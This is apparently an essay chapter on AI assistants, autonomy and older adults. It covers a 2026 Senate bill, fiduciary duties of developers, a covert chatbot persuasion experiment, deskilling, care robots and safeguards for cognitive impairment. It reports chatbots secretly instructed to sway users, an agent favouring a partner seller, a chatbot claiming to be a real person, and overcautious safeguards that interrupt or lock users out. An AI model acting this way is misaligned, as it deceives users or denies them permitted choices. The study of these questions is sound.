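Senators Mark Kelly, Rick Scott and Roger Marshall introduced the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 24 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. Fillip (2026), in *AI and Aging*, explains that the bill would have the National Institute on Aging ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI affects people aged 65 and over. The bill contains no rules for companies.

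PolicyRisk's *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists companionship, health information, daily tasks and caregiving among the topics the study would cover. The researchers would also have to account for dementia, disability and digital literacy, which most surveys of chatbot use leave out. Wongbandue and Riley would both fall within the study's scope, but the man with bromide poisoning would be five years too young. The researchers could start to estimate how common such harms are, particularly if they asked hospitals to record when a patient had followed a chatbot's advice.

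The bill had gone no further by September 2026, and Age in Place Tech's *AI, tech and older adults* lists it among several bills on older people and technology that have stalled at an early stage. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless the Senate and the House both pass it within a few weeks, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

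## Arguments over autonomy and protection

A message to Thongbue Wongbandue's family might have kept him from setting out for New York. But a similar message to the family of Charles, who is over 80 and had an AI compare the bids for his heat pump, would insult him. Anyone who writes rules for assistants, or sets one up for a parent, has to decide how much risk to leave to the user. That decision depends partly on whether people who hand choices to an assistant are running their own lives or giving up control of them.

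### Delegation as self-government

Defenders of delegation argue that people govern their lives by deciding what matters to them, and that they needn't do every task themselves. A woman who lets a chatbot plan her meals so that she can paint in the mornings has made a more important decision than what to eat. The argument assumes that she chose this for her own reasons, that the chatbot serves her goals, and that she can go back to planning meals herself.

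Disability law offers some support for the view that help often makes autonomy possible. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges governments to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise legal capacity, the power to make decisions that the law recognises. Lawyers call this supported decision-making. A man with a learning disability who needs a friend to explain a lease keeps the right to sign it or refuse. A chatbot that puts a pension letter into plain words could similarly help a woman decide for herself when she would otherwise give the letter to her son and do as he says. But if she has the chatbot draft a reply and sends it unread, the chatbot is deciding for her.

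Danaher also argues in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, written when the main examples were Siri and Google Assistant, that assistants could help people who are short of money or time. Research on scarcity suggests that these people have less attention left for anything else, and an assistant could take on some of their mental work. The freed attention helps them pursue their own ends only if they use it for something they care about, which an assistant can't guarantee.

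Danaher also checks assistants against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for an autonomous choice. The person needs reasons she can understand, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Assistants may improve her options by cutting an unmanageable list to a short one, which is what many older people say they want. It is less clear that she meets the first condition if she always follows a single recommendation without understanding it, although she may still have good reasons for trusting the assistant. Danaher sees a serious problem only when deferring has become completely automatic. Delegation is therefore easier to defend at first than after years of use, when she may no longer think of it as a choice.

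### How an assistant differs from an accountant

Danaher leaves his tax return to an accountant, and most people depend on a spouse or a doctor for something. If that doesn't threaten their autonomy, it is hard to see why a chatbot that plans dinners should. This comparison shows that dependence is normal, but not that it is safe. A widower who never learned to cook may have depended on his wife for fifty years without trouble, then struggled to feed himself after she died.

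Human helpers also have reasons or duties to look after the person who relies on them. A wife wants her husband to eat well, and an accountant has professional duties to her clients and could lose her career for taking secret commissions. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in another person's best interest, does not currently extend to conversational AI. If an advertiser's interests conflicted with a user's, the assistant could favour the advertiser without the user knowing.

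*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that buys from the more expensive of two sellers because its company has a deal with that seller, yet still pays less than the user's maximum. Such an agent is helpful but disloyal. Suppose the woman with diabetes lets an agent spend up to $60 a week on groceries. If it spends $58 each week on food she could have bought for $50, she stays within her budget and might not feel cheated, but she loses $416 a year.

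In this example, the company is disloyal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, therefore places the duty on developers, because they control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, users can't check whether it works in their interests, and users rely on it more as they tell it more. Lange argues that a developer who designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned in effect undertakes to act for the user, and so owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Doctors and teachers also have power over people but, unlike developers, can't redesign the whole relationship at will.

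Like accountants, AI companies have an interest in repeat business. But a good physiotherapist tries to help her patients stop needing her, while a company that tunes its assistant to keep people coming back has a reason to keep them dependent. Lange counts this as a conflict of loyalty even if no user is harmed. The duties Lange proposes are moral ones, and scholars still dispute an older plan to treat digital companies as fiduciaries for people's information.

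Danaher is less alarmed by commercial motives, arguing that churches and states shaped people's choices for centuries, often more harshly than an app does. Danaher adds that a few well-known companies are easier to hold to account than many obscure ones, and that users can choose a smaller assistant or none. This last point applies better to confident users than to beginners, since someone who needed her grandson to set up one assistant is unlikely to compare three. Still, companies' lack of a duty of loyalty to users is a reason to impose one, but it doesn't show that she should plan her dinners without an assistant.

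### What covert persuasion achieved

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot provider could quietly change its users' opinions. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot platform they had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

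The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (plausible range −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was statistically detectable but still only a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot persuaded people less than the open one partly because it rarely had a chance to make its case. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the argument. Even those who did see it changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is weak persuasion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs.

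These results are reassuring about political opinions, but less so about everyday advice. A woman who asks for menus every Sunday brings up food herself, so a chatbot that favoured one brand could promote it 52 times a year without changing the subject. In another experiment, closer to her situation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income and nearly half the effect of the open conversation. Some of the shift remained three weeks later.

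An AI agent wouldn't need to persuade her, because it could put the brand in the basket itself. Velez and colleagues also didn't study older people in particular, and their participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. People who aren't expecting it may be less likely to notice it.

### Judgement in small choices

The main philosophical argument against delegation is that judgement is a skill people keep by using it. Most of the practice comes from small decisions, which people hand over first. Someone who stops making them may become worse at large ones. Green applies this argument to moral decisions in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, taking up an idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. He argues that people who delegate these decisions to AI will lose skill at making them unless they take care not to.

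The argument is stronger for some requests than for others, since choosing between fish and lentils gives little practice in moral judgment. An older man might ask a chatbot whether to lend his grandson money again, or whether to tell his sister that he is ill. His decades of practice at such questions may protect him, but answering them also requires knowledge of the grandson and the sister that a chatbot doesn't have.

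Danaher answers a broader version of the argument, from the writer Nicholas Carr, who fears that relying on automation will weaken people's minds in general. Carr cites an experiment in which people given on-screen hints solved a river-crossing puzzle faster at first, but those without hints did better in the long run and remembered the solution better eight months later. Danaher accepts that people can lose a skill this way but denies that the loss always matters. For example, his bank's software sorts his spending and suggests a budget, so he no longer keeps a mental tally, but he saves more money than before.

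On this view, Carr has to show that the damage spreads beyond the delegated task, or that it destroys an ability whose loss makes life much worse. Evidence that people give up sooner just after losing an AI assistant is at most a hint that the damage spreads. Danaher suggests avoiding AI where a task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill is likely to spread and the practical benefit is small. By that test, Christine should keep cooking from her own recipes and Vicki can hand over her tax columns.

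Danaher also doubts that people need to keep up their skills in case they lose access to modern tools, since total disconnection is rare. Losing access is less rare in later life, when people may forget a password or become unable to see the screen even though the service still works.

Some acts lose their value when somebody else performs them. Danaher discusses this objection, which comes from the philosopher Evan Selinger, in relation to apps that send affectionate messages on a schedule. Such a message may matter because the sender was thinking of the other person at that moment. A chatbot can write a better complaint to a broadband company than most people can, and nothing is lost. However, if a man has it write to a friend whose husband has died, the letter may be more graceful, but he won't have spent half an hour thinking about her.

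### Company, deception and neglect

Critics of machine care argue that a machine doesn't care about anyone, so a person who takes comfort from its concern is comforted by something false. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) concluded that trying to substitute robots for genuine social interaction is both misguided and unethical. IEET, a technology ethics institute, published a summary of the future Sparrow and Sparrow feared, in which robots dominate the care industry and younger people gradually forget the old.

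Machines have become much better at conversation since 2006. *Robots in aged care*, a later paper, acknowledges that pessimistic estimates of robots' abilities may prove wrong, and that a robot that helps people stay at home is an attractive idea. Objections that rely on robots being clumsy will therefore weaken with each new model, but the objection that nobody is really there would still apply however well machines converse.

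But not everyone who enjoys a machine's company is mistaken about what it is. Deborah, who sometimes thinks of Alexa as her best friend, presumably knows that Alexa is a speaker. People also get comfort from novels and from talking to the dead. Human carers deceive too, for instance when a nurse tells a woman with dementia that her late husband is at work. Wongbandue's case was worse because the chatbot insisted that it was a real person.

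The objection that robots encourage neglect is harder to answer, because neglect could happen even if every user understood exactly what the machine was. A son who knows that his mother has a robot may feel less guilty about missing a visit, and a council may feel less pressure to fund a visiting service. Defenders reply that many people would otherwise spend the evening alone, and that refusing them a robot won't bring them visitors. They are right about the individual user. But she may be alone because of earlier budget cuts, so officials who compare robots only with no company at all will keep finding that robots are worth buying.

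### Care systems that act unasked

The woman with her Sunday menu asks for help, but many care systems act without being asked. In *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, Huang (2026) studied how this affects people's sense of running their own lives. In Hangzhou, China, 233 people with an average age of 70 each read one of two descriptions of a community care system. In one, the system continuously collected information about people's health and routines, issued alerts and suggestions, and used them to shape later care. In the other, it mainly recorded and displayed information, and the older person and the staff discussed what to do.

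People who read about the more active system rated their autonomy at 3.66 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.06 for the others. They also felt more strongly that the system was making decisions for them and watching them, and these two feelings accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in autonomy ratings.

The descriptions differed in more than technology, since only the less active system left the arrangements open to discussion. A nurse who decided everything without asking might have lowered the scores just as much. The participants were also imagining a system rather than living with one.

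Huang then surveyed 298 older people in Hangzhou and Ningbo who had used such services or come into contact with them. Those who thought the system was more involved in their care felt less autonomous. The link between an active system and the feeling that it was taking over decisions was more than twice as strong among people with low digital literacy as among those with high digital literacy. Digital literacy made no clear difference to the feeling of being watched. Digital literacy classes might therefore help people treat a system's output as advice, but they probably won't make a sensor in the bedroom less intrusive. A single survey can't rule out that people who already felt powerless noticed the system more.

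Huang suggests that an app people consult for themselves may leave them more freedom to decide. The results therefore have little bearing on someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, and more on an agent that rewrites a user's grocery order after a high glucose reading. They are also relevant to safety features, which are designed to act without being asked.

### Interruptions for safety

When a conversation turns to distress, many chatbots suggest talking to a friend or a professional, remind the user that they are software, or stop. People whom Shi and colleagues interviewed about emotional support often disliked this. One woman called the suggestion to turn to friends "a feeling of rejection". A 50-year-old man felt that the AI was controlling him by deciding whether he could continue the conversation. Another woman said the chatbot opened with encouragement and closed with disclaimers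 that made her feel "totally being wiped off". The reminders that New York requires could have the same effect if they come at a bad moment.

Interruptions may also fail to protect people. One man said he would keep trying chatbots until one gave him the answer he wanted, so a careful service could lose him to a careless one. A 76-year-old woman who lives alone thought she would break down if AI were her only support and it refused to help.

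Most of them didn't object to limits as such. They wanted the chatbot to let them choose whether to continue or stop, or to signal concern gradually, for example with a colour that changed as the subject became more sensitive. They accepted suggestions more readily when these were presented as invitations than as decisions already made for them.

The interviews show how interruptions feel but don't measure how often they prevent harm. Everyone in the study already used AI to express their feelings, so it would have missed anyone who took a chatbot's advice to ring a friend and never went back. A choice to continue is also weak protection for someone who badly wants to continue, as Wongbandue almost certainly would have. Companies have their own reason to like these proposals, because a chatbot that interrupts less will usually keep people talking longer.

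### Safeguards for people with cognitive impairment

In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already encountered stronger safeguards. They interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate cognitive impairment, and 14 family members and doctors who described other people in their care. The systems these people used included medical question-answering assistants, health apps, memory exercises and companions. Some did not give diagnoses, some limited long chats, and some required a relative's approval before the user could act.

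Almost everyone with mild impairment found some of these safeguards excessive. When a 60-year-old man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a scan of a second person's face. Another man could have made some decisions himself, but the system kept telling him to consult his family. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. One woman argued that the safeguards were barriers, because tasks she could once finish alone now took many steps and other people's help.

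Some safeguards helped people think for themselves. One app asked a woman whether she had eaten that day, and when, before it gave any advice, and she found she could still remember some things if she took her time. A man who had lost his medicine found it after an assistant asked him to think back to a particular drawer. But the same questions wore people out when they were tired, so people need a way to turn off even this kind of help.

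Meng and colleagues found that, in judging the safeguards, carers valued control and having someone accountable, while users with mild impairment cared more about their own judgement and dignity. A lock that needs a relative's approval settles that disagreement in the relative's favour. The researchers appeal to the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks.

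Complaints nearly disappeared among people with severe impairment, but a carer represented each of the 11. These users may have been content, or they may have lost the ability to object. In some cases, a carer was already pressing the buttons. One man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at such limited information but that it was now "just right for me", so some people's wishes do change. Still, designers who rely on carers' satisfaction could mistake a user's silence for approval.

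### Age or ability

A company could avoid assessing each user's mental capacity by switching safeguards on at a set age. Critics would call this ageist, with good reason. One source lists ageism among the threats to older people's autonomy, along with physical and cognitive decline, and notes that people who absorb the stereotype of the weak old person come to think less of themselves and face a higher risk of mental illness. A safeguard that treats a competent 70-year-old woman as incapable could do a little of that harm every time it appears.

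Age is also a poor guide to who needs help. Suppose one person in ten over 65 has an impairment that makes a relative's approval useful. A rule requiring that approval for everyone over 65 would restrict nine people who don't need it for each one who does, and would miss a 50-year-old with a brain injury.

The usual answer is to match safeguards to a person's ability and wishes, which requires the assistant to assess that ability. Meng and colleagues suggest using signs such as slow replies, changes in how someone uses the system and expressions of frustration. This would mean watching users continuously, which made the people in Huang's experiment feel less in charge. It would also lead to mistakes. A system that timed Carolyn's typing, for example, could mistake her arthritis for confusion. Relying on a person's wishes is also difficult, because someone whose judgement is failing may be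 the least willing to accept a check on it.

Some safeguards can depend on the decision instead of the person. An agent could ask every user, of any age, to confirm a payment to somebody new, and hold a large one for a day. This would single nobody out and would delay most people by a few seconds. It works best against fraud and hasty mistakes, but does little for someone who has been deceived for weeks and is sure that he wants to pay.

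### Who decides when memory fails

English law offers a useful model. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person's capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time, and an unwise choice isn't treated as proof that they lack it. Someone might be able to choose their dinner but not to sell their house. The app that required a second person's face to change a reminder didn't distinguish between decisions in this way. Meng and colleagues recommend that apps show users which decisions need approval and why, and let them say which ones they can still make alone.

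When a person really can't decide, relatives usually know them best but aren't always safe to rely on. A daughter who approves every payment could be stealing, and an honest one may refuse anything that worries her. A record of approvals that a second relative or a professional can read would offer some protection against both. Doctors are more accountable but know less about how the person likes to live. If nobody chooses, the company's default settings apply, which is one reason Lange extends duties of care and good faith to whoever controls when a system intervenes.

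People can also decide in advance, as AARP's participants wanted to. This works well for choosing an emergency contact, but it is harder when the person later wants something different. Suppose a man of 70 instructs his family never to give him an AI companion, because he finds the idea degrading. At 82 he has dementia, a neighbour has shown him one, and he looks forward to it every evening. The United Nations committee that oversees the disability convention says that when a person's wishes are unclear, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not on their own idea of the person's best interests. That standard would stop his children from removing the companion merely because they dislike it, but it doesn't settle whether they should follow the will he had at 70 or the one he has now.
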